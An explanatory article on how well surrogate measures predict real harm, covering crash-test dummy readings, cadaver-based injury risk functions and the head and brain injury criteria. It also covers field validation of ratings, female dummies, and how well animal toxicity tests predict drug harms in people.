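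### The same reading can mean different things

Lee and Craig also fitted a curve relating injury risk to the compression of the cadavers' chests. By their logistic equations, 30 millimetres of compression corresponds to an injury risk of about 8% in a cadaver and 48% in the dummy. The risk reaches 50% at about 41 millimetres in the cadaver and 31 in the dummy. The dummy's chest generally compressed less than the cadavers' did in the same conditions, so a given compression in the dummy corresponds to a more severe crash than the same compression in a cadaver.

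The dummy's chest also deformed differently from the cadavers'. The cadavers tended to fold around the belt and usually compressed most at the breastbone, while the dummy compressed most at the lower ribs near the buckle. In many cases the belt did not touch that part of the cadaver.

An analyst who applied the cadaver curve directly to this dummy's readings would therefore badly underestimate the risk. *Investigation of the THOR Anthropomorphic Test Device for Predicting Occupant Injuries during Spacecraft Launch Aborts and Landing* takes its chest compression limits for astronauts directly from cadaver data, on the assumption that THOR's chest is biofidelic. The error may be smaller for THOR, but the small-female results show that this assumption can lead to a large one.

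A risk function is also specific to one dummy design. After rear-seat tests at 56 km/h damaged parts and sensors in the small-female THOR, engineers redesigned its chest. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) describes new sled tests to compare the current version with the cadavers again.

Dummies of the same design differ slightly. NHTSA proposes to accept a small-female THOR if its chest response in a standard impact is within 10% of the average. If two dummies at opposite ends of that range differed as much in a crash, one might read 27 millimetres and the other 33. On the Weibull curve, those readings correspond to risks of 36% and 58%, so two acceptable dummies could give quite different estimates of risk for the same crash.

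### The Head Injury Criterion

The usual measure for the head, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), has a less direct connection to the injury it is meant to predict. Engineers calculate it from the acceleration of the dummy's head:

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }

Here a(t) is the acceleration at time t, in multiples of gravity (g), and the integral runs from t₁ to t₂, in seconds. Engineers average the acceleration over a short interval, raise that average to the power 2.5 and multiply by the interval's length. They repeat this for every possible interval up to a maximum length, now 15 milliseconds in US tests, and keep the largest result.

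For a constant 60 g lasting 15 milliseconds, the calculation is

0.015 × 60^2.5 ≈ 418

Doubling the acceleration multiplies the result by about 5.7, while halving the duration only halves it. A short, sharp blow can therefore score higher than a longer, gentler one. The US limit is 700, which a constant acceleration of about 74 g would reach in 15 milliseconds.

Eppinger and colleagues trace the formula to work by Gurdjian and co-workers in 1955. Doctors had noticed that about 80% of people with concussion also had a simple skull fracture. Researchers can fracture a cadaver's skull but can't give it a concussion. Gurdjian's group reasoned that the load needed to cause the fracture would also indicate the load that injures a living brain.

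In 1960 Lissner and colleagues plotted the head acceleration that people could supposedly tolerate against its duration. This plot became the Wayne State tolerance curve. According to UBC Wiki, someone drew the curve by hand through the results of cadaver drop tests. Gadd converted it into a severity index in the 1960s, and in 1971 Versace proposed a version of the present formula to agree with the curve.

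The formula thus uses skull fracture in the dead as a surrogate for brain injury in the living. The 80% figure only partly supports this, since one in five people with concussion had no such fracture, and a load that leaves the skull intact can still injure the brain.

### Head rotation

The main objection to HIC is that it ignores rotation. It uses only the head's linear acceleration, so a head that spun violently about a stationary centre of gravity would score zero. Researchers suggested in the 1940s that rotation injures the brain. Later animal experiments indicated that rotation can deform nerve fibres enough to impair their function, according to Takhounts, Craig and colleagues (2013) in *Development of Brain Injury Criteria (BrIC)*.

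Their proposed measure, BrIC, uses the head's greatest speed of rotation about each of three axes:

BrIC = √[ (ωₓ/ωₓC)² + (ωᵧ/ωᵧC)² + (ω_z/ω_zC)² ]

Each ω is the head's rotational speed about one axis, and the matching value marked C is the critical speed for that axis. A head that reached half the critical speed about all three axes would score √0.75, or about 0.87. An earlier version used a single critical speed for every direction, but computer models showed that the brain deforms more easily when the head rotates about some axes than others.

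To set the critical speeds, Takhounts and colleagues started with 67 experiments on monkeys, baboons and miniature pigs. They scaled the animals' head movements to human size and applied them to two computer models of a human head. The models calculated how far the brain tissue stretched, and the group related this stretching to the animals' injuries. Finally, the group struck dummy heads with a pendulum, collected readings from 223 crash tests, and used the models to find which rotational speeds produced a dangerous amount of stretching.

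The stretching itself can also serve as a measure of risk. One measure is the greatest strain anywhere in the brain, and another is the share of the brain that stretches beyond a set limit. Both require a computer simulation for every crash, whereas BrIC can be calculated from the dummy's readings alone.

BrIC includes a cause of injury that HIC leaves out, but its link to human injury is weak too. Takhounts and colleagues name the lack of human injury data as one of its main limitations. Their readings from college football players with sensors in their helmets gave only an approximate check on concussion. The animal data mostly concerned severe injuries, so the group used the ratios between HIC's risk curves to estimate the risk of milder and more extreme ones. BrIC therefore depends partly on HIC, and the group recommends using the two together.

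### Broken ribs in 113 cadaver tests

A risk function can also predict injury directly from the conditions of the crash, without a dummy. In *Reassessing PMHS Rib Fractures in Front Sled Tests to Improve Modern Restraint Systems* (2024), Brumbelow, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, collected 113 frontal sled tests on cadavers wearing ordinary three-point belts. Some tests also had an airbag, a knee bolster (a surface below the dashboard that stops the knees), or both. In 54 of the tests, the cadaver had six or more broken ribs.

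Brumbelow used logistic regression to model the probability p of that outcome. With his coefficient for speed converted to single kilometres per hour, the equation is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −6.639 + 0.195v + 1.889F − 2.337A − 2.012K

Here v is the change in speed during the crash, in km/h. F is 1 for a female and 0 for a male. A is 1 if the test had an airbag, K is 1 if it had a knee bolster, and each is 0 otherwise.

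For a male with neither an airbag nor a knee bolster, at a speed change of 40 km/h, the right-hand side is −6.639 + 7.8 = 1.161. The odds of six or more broken ribs are e^1.161, or about 3.2 to 1, which is a probability of 76%. With both, the right-hand side falls to −3.188 and the probability falls to 4%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Speed change of 40 km/h | Neither | Knee bolster only | Airbag only | Both |
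|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 76% | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| Female | 95% | 74% | 67% | 21% |

These percentages look more precise than they are. The 95% confidence interval for the airbag's effect runs from roughly halving the odds to cutting them to a fiftieth. Few of the tests used parts from production cars, and in 22 of the 57 tests with a knee bolster, the bolster was rigid and already touching the knees. Brumbelow advises readers to treat the estimates as broad indications of which restraints help.

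A dummy's chest reading should reflect these large differences, but there is evidence that it does not fully do so. Earlier studies that Brumbelow cites found that the risk at a given Hybrid III reading depended on whether a belt alone or a belt and airbag had loaded the chest. Studies of earlier versions of THOR found something similar. The European crash-rating programme, Euro NCAP, warns in its test protocol that its THOR risk data do not apply when a belt and airbag share the load.

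The dummy's chest reading does not meet Prentice's main condition for a surrogate endpoint, because the restraint, which is the treatment here, still affects the risk of injury after researchers account for that reading.

Seat-belt tension has a similar problem. When Brumbelow replaced the change in speed with peak belt tension in his model, the airbag's estimated benefit disappeared. An airbag takes some load off the belt, so it takes a faster crash to produce the same tension. Comparing tests at equal tension therefore meant comparing severe crashes with an airbag to milder ones without.

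A dummy's legs can affect its chest reading too. THOR has longer thighs than the Hybrid III, so in a similar seating position its knees reach the bolster sooner. In tests that Brumbelow cites, the Hybrid III's knees moved much more like a cadaver's when both dummies started at a similar distance from the bolster.

### How cadavers differ from living occupants

A cadaver has no muscle tone or blood pressure, and it deteriorates, which is a particular problem for brain research. NHTSA's *Biomechanics* lists work on slowing that decay with temperature control and antibiotics.

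The donors' mean age was 67 in the tests that Brumbelow collected and 72 in the small-female tests. Lee and Craig were surprised that age did not predict injury in their sample, since it does in real crashes. They thought this was probably because most of the donors were of similar age, and they advised caution when applying the curve to younger people. A risk function for the average-male THOR does include age, and the small-female curve is close to that function's result for a 61-year-old.

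Adjusting for age may not be enough, because younger donors are not typical of younger drivers. Unless they died suddenly, they were probably less healthy than other people their age, and some illnesses may weaken the ribs. Brumbelow suggests this as one reason age did not predict six or more broken ribs in his data, although it did predict nine or more.

Cadaver researchers also find injuries that doctors would miss in a living patient. In a study by Crandall and colleagues that Brumbelow cites, radiologists looked for rib fractures on X-rays of cadavers, and other examiners then counted the fractures at autopsy. The radiologists had seen 44% of the fractures when the cadaver wore only a belt, and 24% when there was also an airbag. Three fractures on an X-ray could therefore mean roughly 6 to 12 at autopsy. Brumbelow treated nine broken ribs in a cadaver as equivalent to an AIS 3 injury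 in a living person, whereas Lee and Craig used three in their main analysis. If examiners found those three at autopsy, an X-ray in a hospital might have shown only one, and the resulting curve would overstate the risk of what doctors record as a serious injury.

The difference between 44% and 24% could also distort comparisons of restraints. If X-rays of living people miss fractures in the same way, hospital records will exaggerate how many fractures airbags prevent. A single correction factor would not solve this, because the share of fractures that radiologists missed varied widely between cadavers.

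Even when the threshold for serious injury was set at nine broken ribs, cadavers tested with both an airbag and a knee bolster were seriously injured more often than drivers of similar age in real crashes. The cadavers' weaker bones may explain part of the difference, but Brumbelow notes that many of the sled tests simulated a full-width collision with a rigid wall, which stops a car more abruptly than most real crashes do.

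## Do crash tests predict injuries on real roads?

Crash researchers have far more data on the harm they want to predict than most people who rely on surrogates. In the United States, NHTSA records fatal crashes and a yearly sample of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Researchers can check criterion validity directly by comparing laboratory results for a car model with the injuries people suffered in that model on the road.

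### Ratings and deaths

NHTSA rates new cars through its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Brumbelow works, publishes its own ratings. Several studies that Brumbelow cites found that a car's overall rating in frontal tests correlates with the risk of death on the road and of injury to several parts of the body.

Such studies pair each car model's test result with its road record, much as medical statisticians pair two results from each trial. But nobody assigns drivers to cars at random. Careful people may prefer highly rated cars, wear seat belts more often and have fewer severe crashes. Higher ratings would then correlate with fewer deaths even if the tests measured nothing useful.

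Weight is another confounder. Suppose a car of 1,200 kilograms and one of 1,800 kilograms meet head-on at a combined speed of 100 km/h and stay locked together. Momentum is conserved, so

m₁Δv₁ = m₂Δv₂

where m is each car's mass and Δv its change in speed. The two changes must add up to 100 km/h, which gives 60 for the light car and 40 for the heavy one. In Brumbelow's model of cadaver tests, a male with an airbag and a knee bolster has a 4% risk of six or more broken ribs at 40 km/h and a 67% risk at 60. A test against a fixed wall leaves this difference out, because each car has only its own weight to stop. The two cars could earn the same rating and have very different records on the road, unless researchers adjusted for weight.

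The earliest study on Brumbelow's list, from 1994, compared NCAP results with deaths in head-on collisions. This design removes some confounding, because both drivers are in the same crash and a reckless driver endangers both. The drivers can still differ in age and belt use, and their cars can differ in weight.

Even a sound correlation between overall ratings and real injuries would not validate every reading that contributes to the rating. A car may protect people mainly because its cabin keeps its shape, whatever the dummy's chest sensor records. The chest seems to be a weak point. Brumbelow reports that the risk of serious chest injury has not fallen as ratings improved, although risks to other parts of the body have. About half of drivers aged 60 or over in cars that IIHS rates "good" would suffer a serious chest injury in a crash roughly as severe as the test.

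### THOR's chest readings and 57 real crashes

In 2022, Brumbelow and other IIHS researchers compared 35 crash tests, each with a THOR dummy in the driver's seat, with 57 real crashes of vehicles of matching design. They wanted to know which of the dummy's readings predicted the drivers' injuries.

NHTSA's risk function gives a clear expectation. For a 40-year-old, with R as the largest compression in millimetres at any of THOR's four measuring points, the risk of serious chest injury is

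F(R) = 1 − e^(−(R/58.183)^2.977)

The risk of injury is 28% when the dummy's chest is compressed by 40 millimetres and 35% at 44 millimetres, so the extra 4 millimetres raise the odds of injury by about 40%. In the real crashes, however, an extra 4 millimetres of compression in the matched test was associated with 48% lower odds of injury.

Chest compression in the older Hybrid III dummy did a little better, predicting moderate injuries to some extent but not serious ones. The best single predictor was peak tension in the shoulder belt, which does not depend on a chest sensor. Occupants of cars with higher belt tension in the test had higher odds of both moderate and serious injury on the road.

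The researchers suspected that THOR responds wrongly when a belt and an airbag press on its chest together. In cars where other readings suggested that the airbag was carrying more of the load, the dummy's chest compressed further, yet drivers had a lower risk of injury. An airbag spreads force over the whole chest, and a living chest apparently tolerates this better than the dummy's readings imply. The last section described evidence that the same chest reading carries different risks with different restraints. In this sample, the effect may have been large enough to rank the cars in the wrong order.

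This result calls for caution because it rests on 57 crashes, and the p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction in the odds to a reduction of about 70%. The researchers also examined several readings, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance. On the other hand, random variation in speed, angle and driver's age across real crashes should weaken a true relationship rather than reverse it. The result is some evidence that deeper compression marks a safer car, but better evidence that THOR's compression does not identify the safer cars.

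Treating belt tension as the new target would also be a mistake. Tension in a standard test may predict injury because it is lower in cars whose airbags do more to restrain the driver. But a manufacturer could also lower it by letting out more belt, which would let the driver travel further towards the steering wheel. The drugs in CAST similarly changed a good predictor of death without preventing the deaths.

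### The case for THOR

Laboratory comparisons with cadavers favour THOR. In 2018 sled tests by Albert and colleagues, THOR predicted chest injuries better than the Hybrid III. *Comparative biofidelity of the Hybrid III and THOR 50th male ATDs* (2023) later used data from these tests to compare the dummies across the whole body. The tests reproduced the interior of a Toyota Camry and the deceleration of its official frontal crash test. Albert and colleagues tested eight cadavers of roughly average male size once each, with a knee bolster alone, a bolster and a steering-wheel airbag, or airbags for both the knees and the chest. They tested each dummy twice under each condition.

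The researchers compared the responses using a standard score that runs from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (a perfect match), where anything below 0.58 counts as poor. For chest compression, the Hybrid III scored 0.598 and THOR 0.529. But when the researchers converted the dummies' readings into injury risks, THOR correctly predicted how often the cadavers suffered serious rib injuries, while the Hybrid III greatly underestimated it.

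This mismatch may be partly due to where the researchers measured compression. To compare the dummies with the cadavers, they wrapped bands around the outside of the chest, so their measurements included compression of each dummy's padded jacket. The risk functions use measurements from sensors inside the dummy's chest. The Hybrid III's single sensor will also miss any deeper compression away from the breastbone.

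THOR's advantage therefore rests on a small sample too, and on one car's interior. Newer tests are less favorable to THOR. In *Thoracic Responses of Rear-Seated Midsized Male Surrogates during Frontal Sled Tests*, Albert, Bianco and colleagues (2026) tested both dummies in the rear seats of seven vehicles and cadavers in four. The Hybrid III's chest compressed significantly less in vehicles with advanced restraints. THOR's readings generally followed the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that THOR might be less sensitive to better restraints. The cadaver results did not show which dummy better reflected the restraints' effect. The cadavers' chests compressed less on average with advanced restraints, but again not significantly, and every cadaver had at least nine broken ribs.

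### Why a match with cadavers may not be enough

THOR can agree with cadaver tests and still mispredict injuries in real crashes if cadavers break different ribs from living drivers. Brumbelow looked for such a difference in *Identifying Thoracic Injury Factors* (2024) by comparing 121 real crashes with 86 cadaver tests that used fairly modern restraints. The drivers were all belted and aged 50 or over, their airbags had deployed, and each had broken at least one rib. Brumbelow used photographs of the vehicles to select crashes in which the car was hit straight on, across a large part of its front. The median age was 67 for the drivers and 69 for the cadavers.

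The drivers' rib fractures were in different places from the cadavers'. More than two-thirds of the drivers' fractures were on the side of the chest nearer the middle of the car, where the belt buckles, compared with less than half of the cadavers'. The drivers' fractures were also lower down. Only about a quarter were in the top three ribs, compared with around half in cadavers tested with a knee bolster but no airbag.

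Brumbelow thinks the difference comes from how the body moves. If a bolster stops the knees, the hips stay back and the upper body pitches forward into the shoulder belt, which loads the upper ribs on the door side. If the hips slide forward instead, the belt pulls across the weaker lower ribs near the buckle. The cadaver tests are consistent with this explanation. Tests with a bolster and no airbag, where the body should pitch forward most, produced the highest share of upper and door-side fractures. Tests with an airbag and no bolster, where it should pitch forward least, produced fractures most like the drivers'.

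This is odd, because real cars do have knee bolsters. But living drivers can see a crash coming. In one study that Brumbelow cites, 70% of drivers in frontal crashes braked before the impact, and a leg stretched towards the pedal may meet the bolster differently. People also tense their muscles and push against the wheel. In tests at 48 km/h, cadavers' shoulders moved about 50% further forward than those of tensed living volunteers. Body shape could matter too, since the drivers were much heavier for their height than the cadavers, and a lap belt tends to sit further from the pelvis on a heavier person. But the height of the fractures did not vary with the drivers' body mass, so weight cannot be the whole explanation.

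Some of the drivers' upper rib fractures may have gone undetected, so their injuries may have been closer to those in the cadaver tests than the study suggests. Hospital X-rays miss many fractures that an autopsy would find, and in earlier work with belted cadavers they missed more of those in the upper ribs. Undetected fractures are a weaker explanation for the clustering of fractures on the buckle side. The restraints in the two groups also differed, and Brumbelow could not separate the effect of that difference from the effect of comparing living bodies with dead ones.

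These findings expose a gap in the evidence for the dummies themselves. NHTSA based its risk function for THOR's chest compression partly on 47 straight-on cadaver tests. Brumbelow excluded 21 of them because their restraints were unlike those in modern cars, with excessive belt tension, an inflatable belt or no shoulder belt. An important comparison of THOR's and the Hybrid III's biofidelity used two straight-on test conditions, both with no airbag and with a rigid bolster already touching the knees. That combination of restraints produced the fractures least like those of real drivers, so a dummy tuned to do well in such tests is tuned to conditions that don't represent real crashes.

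### Too much risk, or the wrong order?

Other comparisons with field data have found a different kind of fault with THOR. In *A Comparison of the Mid-Size Male THOR and Hybrid III ATDs*, O'Connor, Kim and colleagues (2022), engineers at Ford and Nissan, examined 54 tests with belted drivers in 20 vehicle models. Each car hit a rigid wall at 56 km/h. THOR's chest readings implied at least four times as much injury as the crash records showed, and the BrIC measure overestimated brain injury at least tenfold.

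If THOR overestimated every car's risk by the same factor, regulators could correct the curve and still learn which cars were safer. The 2022 IIHS result is more troubling because it suggests that THOR's compression readings rank cars in the wrong order. Rescaling the curve can't fix that, because any rising curve assigns higher risk to cars with higher compression.

In a 2023 study, researchers from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology tried to make up for the small number of physical tests by running a computer model of THOR through 1,000 simulated frontal crashes. They drew the speeds, angles, cabin sizes and restraints at random to resemble the mix on American roads. They then estimated the risk of serious rib fracture from THOR's chest compression in several ways, and compared the results with 5,083 real cases, 120 of which involved such fractures. The table gives the change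 in speed at which a 40-year-old's risk of serious rib fracture reaches 50%, on the scale that crash investigators use.

| Basis of the estimate | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| THOR, largest compression at any point | 56 km/h |
| THOR, PCScore | 78 km/h |
| Real crashes, as recorded | 99 km/h |
| Real crashes, if records miss half of serious cases | 85 km/h |
| Real crashes, if records miss 70% of them | 64 km/h |

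PCScore combines the total compression of the upper and lower chest with the differences between left and right. Its predictions came closest to the injuries recorded in real crashes, and the researchers recommended it. But how well it matches depends heavily on how many fractures hospitals miss. If they miss 70%, PCScore underestimates the risk.

The simulations partly support THOR. Its largest compression rose with the severity of the crash, and the change in speed accounted for about 58% of the variation in estimated risk. But the IIHS comparison examined whether THOR's measurements can distinguish a safer car from a less safe one in the same kind of test, and a dummy whose readings reflect crash severity well could still do this badly. The support is also limited because the simulations used a generic cabin and a digital copy of the dummy, so they added another surrogate.

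The researchers also tried adjusting the risk function to match the crash records. It matched only when the curve was so steep that the risk rose from 19% at 60 millimetres of compression to 98% at 70 millimetres, and they advised against using it. The trouble seems to be that THOR's chest compression rises steadily with the speed change up to about 60 km/h and much more slowly above that, while a 40-year-old rarely breaks enough ribs for a serious injury below 60 km/h. The dummy is therefore least sensitive at the speeds where younger adults begin to be seriously injured. The researchers suggest this may be because its designers worked from the bodies of older people.

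### Women in crashes and in crash tests

NHTSA has estimated that women in the front seats of vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009 were 18.3% more likely to die than men in physically similar crashes. The difference fell to 6.3% for model years 2010 to 2020, according to NHTSA's 2026 report. NHTSA's *Interim Report to Congress on Crash Test Dummies* (2022) gives 2.9% for those from 2015 onwards.

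The pattern is less encouraging for nonfatal injuries. In frontal crashes, women have significantly higher odds than men of most kinds of moderate or worse injury, especially to the legs. For most types of serious injury, including chest injuries, NHTSA found no statistically significant difference between the sexes, but there may be one that the sample was too small to detect. In Brumbelow's cadaver data, however, being female multiplied the odds of six or more broken ribs by 6.6, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 23. The donors' age may explain some of the disagreement, since older women lose more bone than men do.

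American frontal crash tests use two sizes of adult dummy. One represents an average man of 78 kilograms, and the other represents a small woman of 49 kilograms, lighter than about 95% of women. Federal safety standards require tests with the small female dummy in both front seats. In the frontal test for NCAP ratings, however, the male dummy is always in the driver's seat and the female dummy in the front passenger seat. Designers derived the early small female dummy largely by scaling, which reproduces a woman's size more accurately than her shape.

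THOR-05F, the small female version of THOR, is meant to correct this. The U.S. Department of Transportation says its shape and crash response are based on female bodies. The department announced the design in November 2025, and NHTSA published drawings and test procedures, so manufacturers can now buy the dummy and experiment with it. NHTSA ran more than 570 tests on four of the dummies and found no problem with their consistency. But as of its 2026 report, NHTSA was still working on the seating procedure, an updated biofidelity report and the injury criteria, which are needed to turn the dummy's readings into official estimates of risk.

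US rules do not yet require anyone to use the female dummy, THOR-05F. The Department of Transportation will consider using it in testing only after publishing a final rule. The title of NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* is premature, since the article says the dummy is not expected in new-car safety testing until 2027 or 2028. In October 2026 the organisation Women Drive Too was still urging NHTSA to move faster, according to Targeted News Service. The male THOR is not much further along, as NHTSA proposed adding it to the regulations in 2023 and carmakers were still commenting on its design in November 2026.

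Even when it arrives, THOR-05F will represent a small woman, not an average one. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Astrid Linder, Anders Kullgren and Svensson (2026) tested average-sized dummies of both sexes. They studied whiplash, an injury to the soft tissue of the neck that is common in low-speed rear impacts. Most car models protect men from whiplash better than they protect women. They chose seats from two cars, the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4, because records of real crashes had already shown significant differences between how well these cars protected women and men. They ran the rear-impact tests at 16 km/h.

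The male and female dummies responded noticeably differently, and the researchers concluded that results from one cannot substitute for results from the other. They describe the study as the first of its kind to link average-sized models of both sexes to injuries on the road. The design is good because it starts from seats whose real-world performance is known. But it used only two seats, and a dummy whose readings were unrelated to injury would still rank two seats correctly half the time. Only tests on many more seats could show that the female dummy predicts women's injuries.

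### Designing for the test

Carmakers have a stronger reason to improve what a test measures than what it leaves out. The small female dummy entered US regulations in 2000, and the gap in deaths between women and men is much smaller in later cars, which is consistent with this incentive. But airbags and belts also changed in many ways over the same years, so the dummy may explain only part of the change. For whiplash, regulators and rating programmes let an average male dummy represent all adults, and most seats protect men better than women, which is also consistent with the incentive.

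How well a crash test predicts injuries depends on the type of collision as well as the shape of the dummy. Of the 190 drivers with broken ribs whom Brumbelow first identified, 69 had been in angled crashes or in small-overlap crashes, which strike only a narrow strip at one corner of the car's front. Small-overlap crashes can miss the main structures that absorb energy, and the drivers' ribs broke in different places than in straight-on crashes.

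IIHS introduced a small-overlap test after many of the vehicles in the sample were built. Brumbelow thinks newer models may do better in driver-side impacts, but is more doubtful that anyone has dealt with the causes of injury in far-side impacts. For a front passenger the sides are reversed, so a manufacturer who strengthened only the driver's corner would leave the passenger exposed in passenger-side impacts, the worst crashes for that seat, and driver-side ratings would not show the problem.

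Adding a test for each neglected type of crash would help only if the dummy could detect the injury. In simulated small-overlap crashes that Brumbelow cites, a computer model of a human body bent at the spine and struck its ribs on the door trim. The model of the THOR dummy, which has a stiffer spine, never touched the door, so its readings would have given an engineer no reason to pad the door.

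## How well do animal tests predict poisoning in people?

Medicines provide much better evidence about poisoning in people than accidents do, because doctors give measured doses and look for ill effects. Drug companies have already tested each medicine on animals, usually a rodent and a larger species such as a dog or monkey. Researchers can compare the two sets of results, and they call the agreement between them concordance.

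### Starting from the people who were harmed

In *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, Olson, Betton and colleagues (2000) collected 221 toxic effects of 150 drugs in people from the records of twelve companies. Each effect was serious enough to end the drug's development, limit its dose, require doctors to monitor patients' drug levels or restrict who could take it. Company staff searched the animal studies for a toxic effect on the same organ system and found one for 71% of the effects in people.

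Larger animals, mainly dogs, showed 63% of the human effects, and rodents, mainly rats, showed 43%. Only 7% appeared in rodents alone, so testing rodents added little to testing larger animals. The results varied a good deal by organ.

| Where the drug harmed people | Cases | Matched in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 11 | 91% |
| Stomach and gut | 41 | 85% |
| Heart and circulation | 36 | 80% |
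| Nervous system | 44 | 70% |
| Liver | 31 | 55% |
| Skin | 14 | 36% |

The matching was generous. Staff already knew what had happened to the patients, and they seem to have counted almost any disturbance of the right organ, so diarrhoea in a dog could match nausea in a person. The animal tests also missed effects that often ended a drug's development. Skin reactions did so in 64% of cases and liver damage in 55%, compared with 10% for gut problems. Low doses do not explain most of these misses, since about 90% of the animal studies that missed the effect had used doses high enough to cause some other toxicity.

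Animal tests predict less well the rare reactions that appear only after a drug goes on sale. Olson and colleagues cite two reviews of drugs that companies withdrew because of severe reactions. Animal data could have predicted 4 of 24 cases in one review and 6 of 114 in the other.

The 71% figure is a sensitivity. Specificity, the share of harmless drugs that animal tests clear, cannot be calculated from the survey because every drug in the sample had harmed someone. A laboratory that called every drug toxic without testing any would have scored 100%. Olson and colleagues acknowledged this gap and said that collecting the missing data would have been impractical.

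### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio combines sensitivity and specificity. It is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds that the harm is present, and each test has two:

ratio for a toxic result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

ratio for a clean result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose a new drug has a 20% risk of damaging people's livers, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). If a toxic result in animals has a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds rise to 1.25 and the risk to 1.25/2.25, or about 56%. If a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the odds fall to 0.2 and the risk only to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%.

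A test with a sensitivity of about 24% and a specificity of about 95% would have both of these ratios. A toxic result is strong evidence of danger because such a test seldom flags a safe drug. But the test misses about three-quarters of harmful drugs, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a drug is safe.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and toxicologists generally consider a ratio above 10 strong evidence. They often invert the ratio for a negative test result, so 0.8 becomes 1.25 and a higher number is more reassuring.

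### Evidence from thousands of drugs

Bailey, Thew and Balls calculated these ratios for 2,366 drugs in *An Analysis of the Use of Animal Models in Predicting Human Toxicology* (2014). The table gives the median for each species. The dog figures come from their companion paper, *An analysis of the use of dogs in predicting human toxicology* (2013). The last column is for a drug that had a 70% chance of being harmless before the animal test.

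| Species | Ratio for a toxic result | Inverted ratio for a clean result | Chance of no harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 253 | 1.82 | 81% |
| Mouse | 203 | 1.39 | 76% |
| Rabbit | 101 | 1.12 | 72% |
| Dog | 28 | 1.10 | 72% |

Taken literally, the ratio for rats means that a toxic effect in rats multiplies the odds of the same effect in people by about 250. Some of that increase may come from treating a missing report as proof that a drug did not have the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of the 2,366 drugs cause a certain effect in people. Animals showed it for 20 of those drugs and for 10 of the other 2,266. The ratio for a toxic result is then 0.2 ÷ (10/2,266), or about 45. If researchers had looked for the effect with only 500 of those 2,266 drugs, the ratio would be 0.2 ÷ (10/500), or 10. The inverted ratio for a clean result would be about 1.2 in both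 cases.

The company that supplied the data assured Bailey and colleagues that effects missing from the records had not occurred, but Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that many animal results remain unpublished. If animals showed effects that went unpublished, the data would wrongly suggest that the tests had missed them, which could make clean results look less reassuring than they are. When Bailey and colleagues left out rare effects, the ratios for toxic results fell sharply, especially in rats and mice, while those for clean results stayed low.

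Two of the three researchers worked for the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, which helped to fund the study, and they concluded that animal tests of drugs cannot be justified. But a study from industry supports their finding about clean results. The publisher Elsevier carried it out with the drug company Bayer, according to Clinical Research News' *Big data study by Elsevier probes how well animal studies predict human* (2018). Clark and Steger-Hartmann's *A big data approach to the concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals* (2018) examined 3,290 approved drugs and more than 1.6 million reports of adverse effects. It found that many animal effects, such as disturbed heart rhythm in dogs, did predict human ones, but that the absence of an effect in animals did not predict safety well.

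Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, reached the same conclusion about clean results. They work for Johnson & Johnson and used records on 7,565 drugs, including some still in development. They also separated small molecules, which include most ordinary pills, from biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies. Some of their ratios for toxic results were:

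| Effect | Small molecules | Biologics |
|---|---|---|
| Rash | 20 | 45 |
| Shortage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell | 16 | 22 |
| Diabetes | 106 | 35 |
| Too much calcium in the blood | 74 | 30 |

Animal tests usually predicted specific effects better than vague ones. Immune-mediated hepatitis, a form of liver inflammation that some cancer drugs cause, had a ratio of 322, while "hepatotoxicity", a label that covers almost any liver damage, had a ratio of 2.2. Fatigue, vomiting and seizures also had low to moderate ratios. Fatigue is hard to recognise in an animal, and rats cannot vomit.

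An effect in animals may still predict a different effect in people. Stomach inflammation in rats had a ratio of about 30 for vomiting in people. An earlier study, *New Associations between Drug-Induced Adverse Events in Animal Models and Humans* (Giblin, Basili and colleagues, 2021), found 3,011 links between animal and human effects, of which 2,952 joined effects with different names. A study that counts only identical effects will therefore miss some useful warnings.

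No species was the best predictor of every kind of harm. Liu and Fan found the highest typical ratios in monkeys, but dogs did well on the gut and blood vessels. Rabbits did relatively well on the eye and on pregnancy when the drug was a small molecule, and mice were the strongest predictor of immune-mediated hepatitis.

The most extreme ratios deserve little trust. Liu and Fan built an AI assistant to answer questions from their data, and it gave a ratio of 3.48 billion for arrhythmia in dogs, which they present as a sign of strong confidence. With 7,565 drugs and at least one false alarm, the ratio could not exceed about 7,600. The larger figure probably arose because the data contained no false alarms, which meant dividing by a number close to zero.

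These databases also record whether an effect occurred, but not how many people it affected or how badly. When Liu and Fan kept only cases where blood levels in animals and people were within a factor of ten, the number of statistically significant effects fell from 850 to 94. Much of that drop may be due to having less data. Still, most of the evidence is about what a drug can do at some dose, not which doses are harmful. One study in the review *Animal to human translation* found that the lowest effective dose was between 1.8 and 50 times as high in animals as in people, so a tenfold safety factor for species differences would not always have been enough.

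### Is a clean animal result reassuring?

The drug industry's main evidence that clean animal results predict safety in people comes from Monticello, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*. They compared animal studies of 182 drugs with the first trials in people, one organ system at a time. When animals showed no toxicity, people showed none in 86% of cases. At a US National Academies workshop, one speaker cited this study to argue that clean results in several species justify high confidence.

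A clean animal result raised the chance of no harm in people only from about 80% to 86%. The study reported a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84%, and 43% of toxic animal results had a match in people. Together these figures imply that people suffered a toxic effect in about 20% of the comparisons, so the chance of no harm was already about 80% without the animal results.

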